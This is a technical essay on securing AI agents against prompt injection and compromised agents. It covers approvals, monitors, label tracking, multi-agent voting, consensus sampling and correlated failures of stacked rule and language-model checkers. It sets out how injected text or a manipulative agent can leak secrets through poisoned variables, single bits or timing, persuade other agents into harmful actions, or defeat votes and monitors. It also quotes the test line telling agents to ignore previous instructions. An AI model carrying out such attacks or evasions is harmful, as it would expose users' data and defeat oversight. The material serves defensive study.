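An approval lets the agent use a sensitive tool after it has read untrusted text. Suppose the agent reads an email and the user approves a reply. If the approval covers the sending tool, it permits the next message, whatever that message says. Before sending the reply, the model may obey the attacker and send private data to the attacker. That message uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply the user wanted to send.

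If the approval covers the exact call, an injected message is sent only if it is identical to the approved reply. Dongol proves that every approved reply is then eventually sent and nothing else is, provided that planted instructions can trigger calls only to the sending tool and the model does not obey them forever.

An attacker who can measure time can still learn a little about the private data. Suppose the model tries to send the attacker this data before the plan sends the approved reply. The monitor normally denies this, but if the data is identical to the reply, the monitor allows the message and it arrives one step early. The attacker learns from the early arrival that the two are the same.

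For the shopping agent, an exact approval would name the item, the price and the delivery address. A hijacked model could not change any of these afterwards, though it could have misdescribed the item when it asked for approval. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of approval screens to future work, but suggest that the screens show the data's labels and origin, which the attacker cannot alter.

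Prudentia lets the user give a broader approval by endorsing a whole text, which the planner may then act on as trusted. For an email that lists ten errands, this replaces ten approvals with one. But if the user overlooks a planted instruction in that email, the label check no longer guards against it. Endorsing a text is riskier than approving a tool for one call, because the planted instruction may lead to several calls with several tools.

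### When the plan's own call carries the secret

A fence stops calls that the attacker adds, but she may not need to add any. Suppose the plan reads a secret, reads an email from the attacker, and sends the email back to her. The monitor revokes the fetching tool but leaves the sending tool available because the plan needs it. The planted text makes the model run a small program that calls no tool and only overwrites the email variable with the secret. The plan then sends the secret in a call that the monitor correctly recognises as part of the plan.

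Dongol calls this case the poisoned variable. The remedy is a sandbox, a separate copy of the memory. An injected program may write to this copy, but the system discards the changes. With a sandbox, the fence theorem extends to injected programs of any length if the fence also covers reads. Otherwise, a program could leak the secret by using it to choose which of two pages to request from the attacker's server.

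CaMeL's tags would mark a copied secret as private, but they may miss a secret that only influences the plan. In one of Dongol's cases, the plan asks the quarantined model a question, then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public, so the tag check allows either. If planted text makes the quarantined model base its answer on the user's private notes, the attacker learns one bit about them. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to prevent this leak by also tagging values with the conditions that led to them, but Dongol has not yet modelled it.

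### What relative security does not cover

Dongol's results apply only to agents whose plan is fixed before they read anything untrusted. Most agents in the experiments so far, like the shopping agent, choose each action after reading the latest page. They have no plan for a reference agent to follow, so the comparison is undefined. The results also assume the planner is correct. If it misunderstands the user and writes a plan to email her calendar to a stranger, the reference agent sends the calendar too, so sending it doesn't violate relative security.

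The definition covers only leaks. An agent can satisfy it and still obey a planted instruction to buy the grey rucksack or delete a file, because doing so may reveal no secret. The monitor would prevent the purchase if it denied the call to the order tool, but that protection comes from denying the call, not from meeting the definition.

The framework also excludes multi-agent systems, side channels (indirect signals such as the size of network packets), and tools whose replies depend on the agent's query. An attacker who runs a search engine, for example, can read private data in the query before deciding what to answer.

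Even a refusal can reveal private information. In one case, an injected call succeeds only if the user has switched on a private setting. The attacker can't see any effect of the call, but if she saw an error message, she would know that the setting is off.

A designer also has to assess the tools together. The summariser is secure if it can only read email or only fetch pages, but it leaks when it can do both.

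A monitor that denies every call is relatively secure, because neither agent then sends anything. The definition does not measure the lost usefulness, since the reference agent has the same monitor and loses just as much. A less obvious case arises with CaMeL-style tags. If the quarantined model writes a reply based on an email and the user's private notes, the interpreter tags the reply as private and the monitor refuses to send it. The quarantined model cannot leak the notes whatever it does, but an honest reply is blocked too. Designers therefore need to measure task completion separately, as Kolluri and colleagues did.

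### Harms that the task itself permits

A monitor that meets Anderson's requirements can prevent any harm that requires a call its rule forbids. Under a fence, even a model that obeys the attacker completely cannot use a revoked tool. With exact approvals, it cannot change the recipient or the amount after the user has agreed to them. These limits hold even against attacks nobody has thought of yet, a guarantee that testing cannot establish for a language-model checker.

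The red backpack task is harder because the user wants the agent to place an order, and the choice of item has to depend on the listings. Under the policies that Costa and colleagues tested, FIDES would allow the order because the planner could decide to buy something before reading any listing, even though the item number would come from a quarantined model that had read the seller's text. A stricter policy could require the item number to be trusted, but then the agent could not buy anything without asking the user.

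Finer labels help to some extent. The shop calculates the ratings and knows what it will charge, so a designer could reasonably label both as trusted and have code check them against the user's limits. The seller's description could then no longer override the price limit or the four-star minimum. But the colour appears only in her description and photograph. The monitor would limit her to passing off a cheap, well-rated grey rucksack as a red one, which is much less than control of the user's account.

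An attacker could do more harm when the agent pays the plumber's bill. The genuine account number and the forged one both come from the email thread and would carry the same label, "untrusted", so the monitor has to allow both payments, deny both, or ask the user.

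## Systems of several agents of which one is sound

A monitor made of ordinary code cannot distinguish the plumber's real account number from a forged one, so a designer might assign that check to another agent. Many systems already divide work among several agents. One plans, another reads email, a third makes payments, and they coordinate through messages in ordinary language. If an attacker takes over the agent that reads email, the payment agent receives messages from an agent the attacker controls, which is a different problem from a planted sentence.

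An agent is sound here if it recognises harmful actions and is robust. Whether one sound agent protects the user depends mostly on how the system turns the agents' judgements into actions.

### Persuasion between agents

A compromised agent can answer a sound agent's objections, which planted text cannot do because the attacker wrote it in advance. If the payment agent objects that an account is new, a compromised email agent can claim to have compared the number with last year's invoice. A model can also learn the fairly simple rule that documents contain information and not orders, but no such rule works for messages from other agents, because agents that ignored each other's requests could not cooperate.

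A false claim becomes more persuasive when the user's own agent repeats it, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes errors as gaining authority each time another agent relays them. For example, a forged account number that passes from the email agent through the planner reaches the payment agent as an ordinary instruction.

### One adversary in the team

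Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, measured how well such manipulation works. Their benchmark, BAD-ACTS, contains five simulated teams of agents and 238 harmful actions, such as deleting the user's files or sending a message that asks for card details. In each run, they told one agent to keep its original role while manipulating the others into a particular harmful action, and each agent took a turn as the adversary. They left out cases where the adversary could perform the action itself, so every success required another agent's help.

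The table gives results for two of the eight models. An action counts as achieved if the attack worked from at least one position in the team, so an attacker who controls one particular agent would usually do worse.

| Environment | How the agents communicate | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | Every agent with every other | 82.3% | 94.6% |
| Personal assistant | Through a central planner | 74.8% | 20.4% |
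| Financial articles | In a hierarchy | 87.4% | 42.4% |
| Code generation | Through a central "CEO" | 81.2% | 30.3% |
| Debate | In a fixed order | 51.9% | 13.0% |

The environments also differ in their tools and tasks, so we can't tell from these figures which structure is safest. Llama's larger version was more vulnerable than its smaller one (81.7% against 67.6%), but that doesn't mean stronger models are easier to manipulate. The adversary always ran on the same model as its victims, so stronger victims also faced a stronger adversary.

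Nöther and colleagues then replaced the adversarial agent with a fixed line telling the agents to ignore all previous instructions. They added this line to either the user's request or the tools' output.

| Model | Adversarial agent | Line in the request | Line in tool results | Relative reduction with a monitoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 67.6% | 52.0% | 27.5% | Not reported |
| Llama-70b | 81.7% | 64.1% | 30.9% | 55% |
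| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | Not reported | Not reported | 27% |
| Mistral | 58.7% | 57.8% | 37.7% | 63% |
| Command-R | 48.6% | 35.7% | 14.0% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.8% | 60.0% | 59.4% | Not reported |
| Qwen3 | 40.1% | 40.6% | 37.6% | Not reported |

They conclude that adversarial agents are much more effective than planted instructions. That is true of most of these models, though for Qwen3 the three attacks did about equally well. But the comparison favours the adversarial agent, because it could attack from several positions and the planted instruction was crude. In the personal assistant environment, the instruction planted in tool results beat the adversarial agent for four of the six models tested with both attacks, by 73.5% to 20.4% for Qwen3.

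The defence was a monitoring agent, called a Guardian Agent, that reads the messages between agents and ends the run if it judges that any agent is acting adversarially. If the 27% reduction for GPT-4.1 applies to the 75.5% in the table, about 55% of the actions would still succeed. The monitor did not noticeably harm ordinary work. A language model rated the plans from runs without an adversary at 3.67 out of 5 with the monitor and 3.56 without it.

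This monitor reads everything the adversary writes, so she can attack it through her messages. Nöther and colleagues leave it to future work to study attackers strong enough to break through the defences. An attacker who only wants to stop the team from working has an easier job, since she can make her agent misbehave openly so that the monitor ends the run.

### Faulty agents and the structure around them

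Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, asked how much useful work a team loses when one member makes mistakes that are hard to notice. They either rewrote an agent's profile so that the agent would make such mistakes or intercepted its messages and inserted errors. They tested six existing systems with three kinds of structure, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

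In a linear system, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat one, all the agents talk back and forth. A hierarchical system has both kinds of communication, usually with one agent above the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, average performance fell by 23.7 points in linear systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 5.5 in hierarchical ones. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, so the ranking of the three structures is more dependable than the sizes of the losses.

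Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience to an agent at the top that sees several versions of an answer. But in both systems the faulty agent was a subordinate, a debater in one and a solver in the other. The result therefore shows the benefit of a sound agent at the top, and a team whose top agent is compromised could do much worse. In two other systems, Huang and colleagues found that performance fell further when the agent giving instructions was faulty than when the agent doing the work was.

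They also found that a comment could persuade the agents to accept a bug. In all six systems, the agents noticed the bug when the code had no comments, but accepted it when a comment claimed that someone had corrected it.

Two additions recovered most of the loss. The Challenger is an instruction to every agent to question the others' work. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects them. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that a linear system of three agents solved.

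| Addition | No faulty agent | Faulty profile | Errors inserted in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

With both additions, the system with a faulty profile recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points it had lost (96.4%), the best case in the paper. However, nobody designed the errors to get past the Inspector. The Inspector can also rewrite every message, so an attacker would gain more by compromising it than by compromising any of the original three agents.

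McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, repeated the linear experiment with newer models of different sizes. They told the coding agent to insert subtle bugs and misleading comments. With the largest model, Qwen 3.5 (27 billion parameters), the share of problems solved fell from 97.6% to 43.9%. Adding a reviewer and a "fixer" at the end of the line raised it to 97.0%, one problem short of the result without sabotage. The smallest models' scores barely fell, because those models could write little working code even without sabotage.

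So the weakness of linear systems seems to come largely from having no agent at the end that can correct the work. McAllister and colleagues warn that their saboteur never adapted to the reviewer or fixer, that only one role was compromised, and that the problems were short. A bug in a large codebase would be harder to find.

Structure has a different effect when messages are lost or damaged by accident. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Messages Go Wrong* that flat systems still completed 53.0% of tasks under these conditions, while sequential and hierarchical ones completed 3.3% and 3.2%. Most of the advantage came from cases where an agent could get the missing evidence by another path. *ResMAS* (2026) similarly found that teams withstood random failures better when they had more agents and more links between them. Against an attacker, extra links can also do harm, because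 her agent can use them to persuade more of the team directly.

### Vetoes, votes and advice

One sound agent is enough to block harmful actions if every such action needs its approval. A sound agent can also prevent harmful uses of a tool that it alone controls. In BAD-ACTS, only the messaging agent can send messages, so if it were sound, no harmful message would go out, whatever the other agents told it. It could not stop a file agent from deleting the user's documents.

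Under majority voting, the protection one sound agent gives depends on how many of the others the attacker controls. Suppose three agents vote on whether to order the grey rucksack, and the sound one always votes no. If the attacker controls the other two, they outvote it, and the user is no safer than with no sound agent. If the attacker controls only one, the third agent decides. If that agent misses 25% of harmful orders, the attack succeeds 25% of the time. Requiring all three agents to approve would stop the order in both cases.

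The general case takes only counting. Let an order go ahead when *t* of *n* agents approve it, and let the attacker control *c* of them:

she can force a harmful order through if *c* ≥ *t*

she can block a legitimate order if *n* − *c* < *t*

If only one of *n* agents is sound, the number of compromised agents, *c*, is *n* − 1. They can force any action through unless the number of votes required, *t*, equals *n*. But if approval must be unanimous, any one compromised agent can block every action. Preventing both forcing and blocking requires *c* < *t* ≤ *n* − *c*, which is possible only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the agents. Majority voting among three agents can therefore tolerate one compromised agent, but not two.

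A faulty agent can block a group's task even when there is no formal vote. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), researchers replaced one agent in a meeting-scheduling task with one that replied promptly but kept making excuses. With one model, the professor's agent often booked the meeting, then cancelled it when the faulty agent raised a conflict. With another model, the professor's agent often left the meeting unbooked while it waited for the professor to decide.

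The counting also assumes that a trusted program collects the votes and that the agents vote without first discussing the question. In the BAD-ACTS debates, where copies of one model try to reach a consensus, a single adversary achieved 74.1% of its goals against Llama-70b. An honest agent that changes its mind in the discussion counts towards *c*. Secret ballots prevent this kind of persuasion, though agents that read the same listing can still make the same mistake.

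Advice from a sound agent can work well among honest agents, as the Challenger's success shows, but it guarantees no protection, because a compromised agent can ignore the advice it is meant to act on. McAllister and colleagues' uncorrected line of agents also included a reviewer, which wrote a report on the code, but no later agent could act on the report, so the saboteur's version was final.

### Robust combiners

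Cryptographers have long studied how to build a secure system from parts they do not fully trust. In *On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives*, Harnik, Kilian and colleagues (2005) define a (*k*, *n*)-robust combiner as a construction that takes *n* candidate schemes for a task and is secure if at least *k* of them are, so a (1, *n*)-robust combiner needs only one secure scheme.

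Pietrzak, in *Non-Trivial Black-Box Combiners for Collision-Resistant Hash-Functions don't Exist*, gives an easy example. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and it is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two files with the same one. Given two hash functions, a designer can join their fingerprints end to end:

*H*(file) = *H*₁(file) followed by *H*₂(file)

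If two files have the same joined fingerprint, both halves of their fingerprints match, so anyone who breaks *H* has broken both *H*₁ and *H*₂. *H* is therefore secure if either *H*₁ or *H*₂ is. Requiring unanimous approval works for the same reason, because a sound agent doesn't approve harmful orders and its refusal is enough to block them.

This protection makes the fingerprint twice as long, and Pietrzak proves that no combiner that uses the hash functions as black boxes can make it much shorter. Joining two good functions also doesn't necessarily give more security than using one. Pietrzak notes that, for a common type of hash function, attacking the joined fingerprint takes little more work than attacking a single one.

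For some tasks, one sound part does not seem to be enough. In oblivious transfer, a sender has two secrets and a receiver obtains one of them. The receiver must not learn the other secret, and the sender must not learn which one the receiver chose. An insecure scheme can leak either the other secret or the receiver's choice. Harnik and colleagues prove that the usual kind of combiner cannot make a secure scheme from two candidates when only one is secure, but they construct a combiner that works when two of three candidates are secure.

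A combiner may also protect one property but not another. A commitment scheme should hide a message and stop the sender from changing it. *Folklore, practice and theory of robust combiners* (Herzberg, 2009) shows that applying two schemes one after the other protects the hiding, while applying both to the same message protects the sender's commitment to it. Neither method protects both properties, so Herzberg combines the two. Agent designers face a similar conflict between blocking harmful orders and letting legitimate ones through.

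Engineers use combiners in practice. A draft standard from the IETF (2026), the body that sets internet standards, combines an older, better-tested method of exchanging keys with a newer one designed to resist quantum computers. Certain security properties should survive even if one of the two methods fails.

These proofs start from an exact definition of what each part must do, but nobody has such a definition of a harmful order. The parts of a combiner also don't try to persuade each other. Even in cryptography, a bad part may not work at all, so Harnik and colleagues set a time limit on each candidate and, where possible, test that it functions. A vote among agents needs a similar deadline, after which silence counts as a refusal.

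### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply the same idea to the outputs of generative models. They are concerned with harm that no checker could find by inspecting an output, such as a secret hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. Their method compares how likely each model was to produce the output. It requires *k* models whose probabilities the system can read, an assumed number *s* of safe ones, and a limit *R* on the number of rounds:

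1. Pick a model at random and let it generate a response.
2. Ask every model how probable that response was.
3. Return the response with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest answers divided by the average of all *k* answers.
4. Otherwise try again, and abstain after *R* failed rounds.

Suppose two of three models are safe. The compromised model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a response containing a hidden account number, and the safe models each assign it 0.0001. The algorithm accepts this response about once in every thousand times it draws it. It always accepts a drawn response to which all three models assign the same probability.

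Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of unsafe responses,

probability of an unsafe response ≤ *R* × average risk of the *s* safest models

If the safe models produce something unsafe once in a million responses and *R* is 10, the risk is at most one in 100,000. The algorithm does not require anyone to identify the safe models or define what counts as unsafe.

This bound holds even with one safe model and *s* set to 1, but a compromised model can then make the algorithm abstain every time. If the sound model always votes no on the rucksack and two compromised models always vote yes, each answer gets zero probability from at least one model, so the algorithm returns neither. The user avoids the rucksack but gets no backpack, as under a unanimity rule.

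To limit abstention, more than half of the models must be safe, and the safe ones must often give the same responses. Kalai and colleagues measure this overlap by taking, for each possible response, the lowest probability that any safe model gives it, and adding these up. The overlap is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never produce the same response. With two safe models out of three,

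probability of abstaining ≤ (1 − overlap / 2)^*R*

For an overlap of 0.2, this is 35% after 10 rounds and about 1% after 44. But with 44 rounds, the risk can be up to 44 times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on their trade-off between worst-case risk and abstention. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that, when all rounds fail, returns one of the best rejected candidates with probability one half. This variant answers more often, but the original bound does not cover the extra answers.

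Kalai and colleagues tested their algorithm on 30 image prompts, with two ordinary sources and one that hid a made-up credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time, but the algorithm never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because both ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely.

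Separately trained language models may overlap very little, especially in long responses, where there are many ways to say the same thing. The method suits short answers better, such as approving or refusing an order. The bound also covers only a single response, so an agent that makes hundreds of calls could leak a secret a few bits at a time. Kalai and colleagues leave longer interactions to future work.

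A safe majority is also hard to preserve when every model reads the same attack. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. When the method uses three models and assumes that two are safe, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least two of them to defeat it. A single jailbreak often works on many models, and an instruction that a seller plants in a listing might too. If it misleads two of the three models, the method may approve the rucksack, even though each model was safe before it read the listing.

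## Whether the errors of stacked checks multiply

A listing that misleads one model may well mislead others, so a second checker can add much less protection than designers would expect from its own test results. Designers often know each checker's miss rate but not how often all the checkers miss the same action. They may multiply the rates to estimate this, which is correct only if the errors are independent.

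### The multiplication argument

Suppose the shopping agent has two checkers, A and B, and places an order only if both approve it. Each misses 10% of harmful orders. For any two checkers,

joint miss rate = A's miss rate × B's miss rate on the orders that A missed

If B also misses 10% of the orders that A missed, the joint miss rate is 1%. The errors are then independent, because B is just as likely to miss an order that A missed as any other order. If B misses every order that A misses, adding B leaves the miss rate at 10%.

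Dung and Mai show how much correlation between failures matters by comparing one safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together once in ten times, which makes the stack ten times more likely to fail than the single technique.

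### Why separately built checks miss the same cases

Software engineers once had similar hopes for N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and the system follows the majority. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate work does not make failures independent. They gave each input a difficulty, θ, which is the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ², so over all inputs

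joint failure rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the programs' average failure rates gives the squared average. The variance is above zero whenever some inputs are harder than others, so the programs then fail together more often than this product, even if the programmers worked separately.

The same holds for checkers. Suppose 80% of harmful orders are easy and every checker catches them, while 20% are hard and each checker misses half of them. Each checker then misses 10% of harmful orders overall. On the hard orders their errors are independent, so two checkers both miss a quarter of them:

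joint miss rate = 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05

Suppose 20% of the orders that checkers should catch are hard to detect, and each checker independently misses half of these and none of the rest. Each checker then misses 10% of the orders overall. Two checkers together let through 5%, and three let through 2.5%, whereas multiplying the overall rates would predict 1% and 0.1%. The joint rates are higher because any order that gets past one checker is a hard one, which the next checker has a 50% chance of missing.

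In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing them with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran a million random tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

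Six of the programs never failed, and every program succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. Yet on some tests as many as eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, the chance of eight or more failing together anywhere in the million tests would have been only about one in 5,300 if their errors were independent. The programmers gave surprisingly similar descriptions of what they had found difficult.

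Littlewood and Miller later modelled failures when developers deliberately use different methods. Each case then has a separate difficulty for each method, and the covariance between these difficulties replaces the variance in the formula. Unlike the variance, the covariance can be negative. If ordinary code misses one fifth of harmful orders and a language model misses a different fifth, no order gets past both, whereas some would if their errors were independent. Combining different kinds of checkers could therefore stop more harmful orders than independent errors would allow, provided that the kinds miss different cases. Adding more checkers of one kind cannot do this.

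Designers sometimes assume that the errors of stacked checks multiply instead of measuring whether they do. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, multiplies the error rates of seven layers. It argues that most of their failures should be only weakly correlated because the layers use ideas from five fields, including aviation safety and computational biology. But in Eckhardt and Lee's model, checks that share no ideas still have correlated failures, as long as some attacks are harder to catch than others.

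*CivicShield* does include a sensitivity analysis, with a parameter ρ that runs from 0 for independent layers to 1 for fully correlated ones:

joint rate = (rate if independent)^(1 − ρ) × (rate of the worst layer)^ρ

If seven layers each let through 30% of attacks, the share that gets through all seven is 0.02% when ρ is 0 and 0.8% when ρ is 0.5. The estimate changes almost fortyfold between these values, and only testing the layers together could show what ρ is.

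### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran such a test on checkers for agents' actions. The data contain 1,119 actions an agent might propose, such as running a command or changing a file. Of these, 560 are labelled as actions to block, 379 as actions to allow and 180 as actions that deserve a warning. Misses are counted only among the 560 actions to block.

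Yang tested one rule layer and four language-model judges. The rule layer comes from AgentTrust, a system Yang also developed, and uses 174 rules to search the text of an action for known patterns. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. They read only the proposed action, as if the agent were already compromised. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checkers, so the results show how errors coincide on a fixed set of cases.

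The rule layer missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and Opus missed 10.5%. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted joint miss rate of 1.4%, and the actual rate was 1.3%, or 7 actions. Haiku also missed 10.5%, so the predicted joint miss rate for Haiku and Opus is 1.1%, but the actual rate was 5.2%, or 29 actions. This is almost exactly the result of the example with easy and hard orders.

These figures count a checker's request for human review as a catch. Yang repeated every analysis with such requests counted as misses.

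### Measuring how far errors coincide

One common measure of the relation between two checkers' errors is the correlation phi. If the checkers miss shares *a* and *b* of harmful actions and jointly miss a share *j*, then

phi = (*j* − *a* × *b*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

Phi is 0 if the errors are independent and positive if they coincide more often than they would by chance. It is about −0.02 for the rule layer and Opus, and 0.43 for Haiku and Opus.

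Phi does not tell a designer how much a stack is worth, so Yang also converts the joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

For two checkers, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The result is the number of independent checkers, each with that average miss rate, that would have the same joint miss rate as the real stack. For the two pairs,

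rule layer and Opus: ln(0.0125) / ln(√(0.134 × 0.105)) = 2.06

Haiku and Opus: ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = 1.32

The rule layer and Opus are worth slightly more than two independent checkers. Haiku and Opus are worth about one and a third.

The lowest possible value is 1 only if both checkers miss equally often. If one is more accurate, the joint miss rate cannot exceed the accurate checker's own rate, which gives the floor

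floor = ln(smallest separate miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

The floor matters when one checker is very weak. Yang also tested a blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions. Paired with a judge, it scored between 1.91 and 1.97 layers. These scores are little evidence that the two checkers' errors were nearly independent, because the floors were between 1.83 and 1.88. The pair would have scored almost as high even if the blocklist had missed everything the judge missed.

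| Pair | Joint misses expected if independent | Joint misses found | Layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.36 |
| Rules and Haiku | 7.9 | 9 | 1.94 | 1.06 |
| Rules and Opus | 7.9 | 7 | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 12.7 | 10 | 2.13 | 1.06 |
| Haiku and Opus | 6.2 | 29 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.0 | 43 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.0 | 49 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
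| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 0.8 | 6 | 1.40 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 0.8 | 6 | 1.40 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 1.4 | 5 | 1.57 | 1.41 |

Misses were significantly correlated in all six pairs of judges but in none of the four pairs that combined a judge with the rule layer. If a request for review counts as a miss, two judges together are equivalent to 1.22 to 1.44 independent layers, and a judge with the rule layer is equivalent to 1.86 to 2.09. By the same count, all four judges together are equivalent to only 1.65 layers, less than the rule layer with any single judge.

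### Other vendors, better rules and unfamiliar cases

The table is only weak evidence that judges from different companies make different mistakes. The pairs that include GPT-5.5 score a little higher than the pairs of Claude models, but their floors are also higher, and much of the gap disappears when requests for review count as misses. Yang also had only an old set of GPT-5.5 verdicts, with no record of the exact model version or settings.

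A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, allows a cleaner comparison because Yang logged every call. If review counts as a miss, DeepSeek paired with each of the other judges was equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as two Claude models, so using judges from several companies did not make their errors independent. DeepSeek paired with the rule layer was equivalent to 1.83 layers.

A checker's own miss rate was also a poor guide to how much it would add to other checkers. Yang took each possible group of three judges, found the harmful actions that all three had missed, and counted how many of these another checker caught. Over the four groups, the rule layer caught 31 and the remaining judge caught 21. When review was counted as a miss, the figures were 86 and 22, although the rule layer missed about as many actions on its own as the typical judge.

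Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud services. With review counted as a miss, the pack reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the layer still caught the same 86 actions that the judges had missed. Nearly all the harmful actions it newly caught had already been caught by all four judges. A developer who measured only the rule layer would have seen a fifth fewer misses, even though the stack as a whole was no safer.

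Adding a checker that misses many harmful actions doesn't help much, even if its errors are independent. In each of the two larger of the three collections, the rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions. In the third, which covers cloud services, databases and similar areas that AgentTrust's default rules were not written for, it missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. At that rate, adding the rule layer would only roughly halve the number of harmful actions a judge lets through, even if its errors were fully independent of the judge's. The rule layer missed so many merely because the cases were unfamiliar. An attacker who knows the rules could write an action that none of them matches.

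### Why independence remains unproven

A test can miss a correlation between the failures of rules and judges because it has too few cases, so finding no correlation doesn't show that they fail independently. Yang therefore set a stricter standard before collecting most of the judges' verdicts again. The rule layer and a judge would count as independent only if a miss by one changed the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two. None of the four pairs met this standard. Three of them had too little data to meet it even if the measured association had been zero.

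A looser standard required phi to be below 0.30. All four pairs met it, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose errors were clearly related, so Yang discarded the standard. The results show only that the test detected no correlation between the rule layer and the judges.

Results on another team's data are less encouraging. Yang ran the rule layer and the Claude judges on 558 risky shell commands, and every checker missed most of them. On a scale where 0 is the floor and 1 means independent errors, pairs that included the rule layer scored between 0.43 and 0.49, and pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. Rules therefore still complemented a judge better than a second judge did. Most of the shared misses beyond what independence would predict seemed to come from commands that were hard for every checker.

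Shared difficulty also explains some of the correlation between judges in the main data, but the share is uncertain. Yang's estimates range from 32% to 62%, depending on which other checkers are used to define a hard case and how "review" is counted. Yang also found that disguised commands, such as encoded ones, fooled two judges at once less often than other commands did.

Wrong labels could produce part of the same pattern, but they probably don't explain all of it. If a harmless action is labeled harmful, several good judges may all allow it and appear to have missed it together. Rules that the project's developers wrote with those labels in view may still block it, making the rule layer appear to catch what the judges miss. But in the collection on cloud services, an independent annotator had confirmed every label, and the judges still tended to miss the same few cases. In the largest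 collection, a version of the rules written before the developers saw the cases gave nearly the same result as the later version.

The individual miss rates are less stable than the pattern across pairs. In 50 of 112 batches, the provider answered with Opus 4.8 although Yang had requested Opus 5, and usually only the log showed the substitution. When Yang later fixed the exact version of every Claude model, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions, whereas Sonnet 5 had missed 95. Pairs that included the rule layer still scored close to two layers, and pairs of judges still scored well below two.

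### Seven defences around one chatbot

Yang compares these results with an earlier study of jailbreaks, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), which put seven defences around the open model Vicuna-7B. Two filters look for unusual text in the prompt, and a guard model classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Two probes look for signs of a harmful request in Vicuna's internal activity. A priming prompt encourages Vicuna to refuse, and the last defence tries several altered copies of each prompt and follows the majority of the answers. An automated attacker searched for prompts that would get past each defence on 100 harmful requests.

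The first version of the study found a positive phi, from 0.30 to 0.75, for all fifteen pairs that could be measured. For some pairs, the joint failure rate was up to 17 percentage points higher than the product of the two checks' individual failure rates. Yang cites these values and took the discarded standard of 0.30 from the lowest.

Alotaibi and colleagues have since revised the study because the attacks on different defences had used the same random choices. If two defences neither blocked a prompt nor influenced the search, the attacker ran the same search against both, and their failures matched for that reason alone. In the revised study, each search uses its own random choices.

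They also added a comparison missing from the first version by attacking Vicuna several times with no defence. Between two such runs, success across requests had an average phi correlation of 0.62. For the fifteen pairs that do not include the guard model, phi was between 0.49 and 0.65, so none of these pairs had clearly more correlated failures than two undefended runs. The failures were far from independent, but most of the correlation (71%, by one estimate) arose because Vicuna was easier to attack successfully on some requests than on others.

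Another reason for the high correlations is that several defences did nothing against this attack. One filter and one probe blocked none of the attacker's 800 prompts, so Vicuna gave the same answers with either as without them, and the two defences' errors matched perfectly. The guard model stopped nearly everything, which left so few failures to compare that its phi with the other defences was close to zero. A low phi can therefore reflect a defence's strength rather than a difference in where it fails.

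Attacking the assembled stack gives designers the more useful result. The table leaves out the guard model, which stopped so many attacks that the other six checks made no measurable difference.

| Six defences without the guard model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Vicuna with no defence | 74% |
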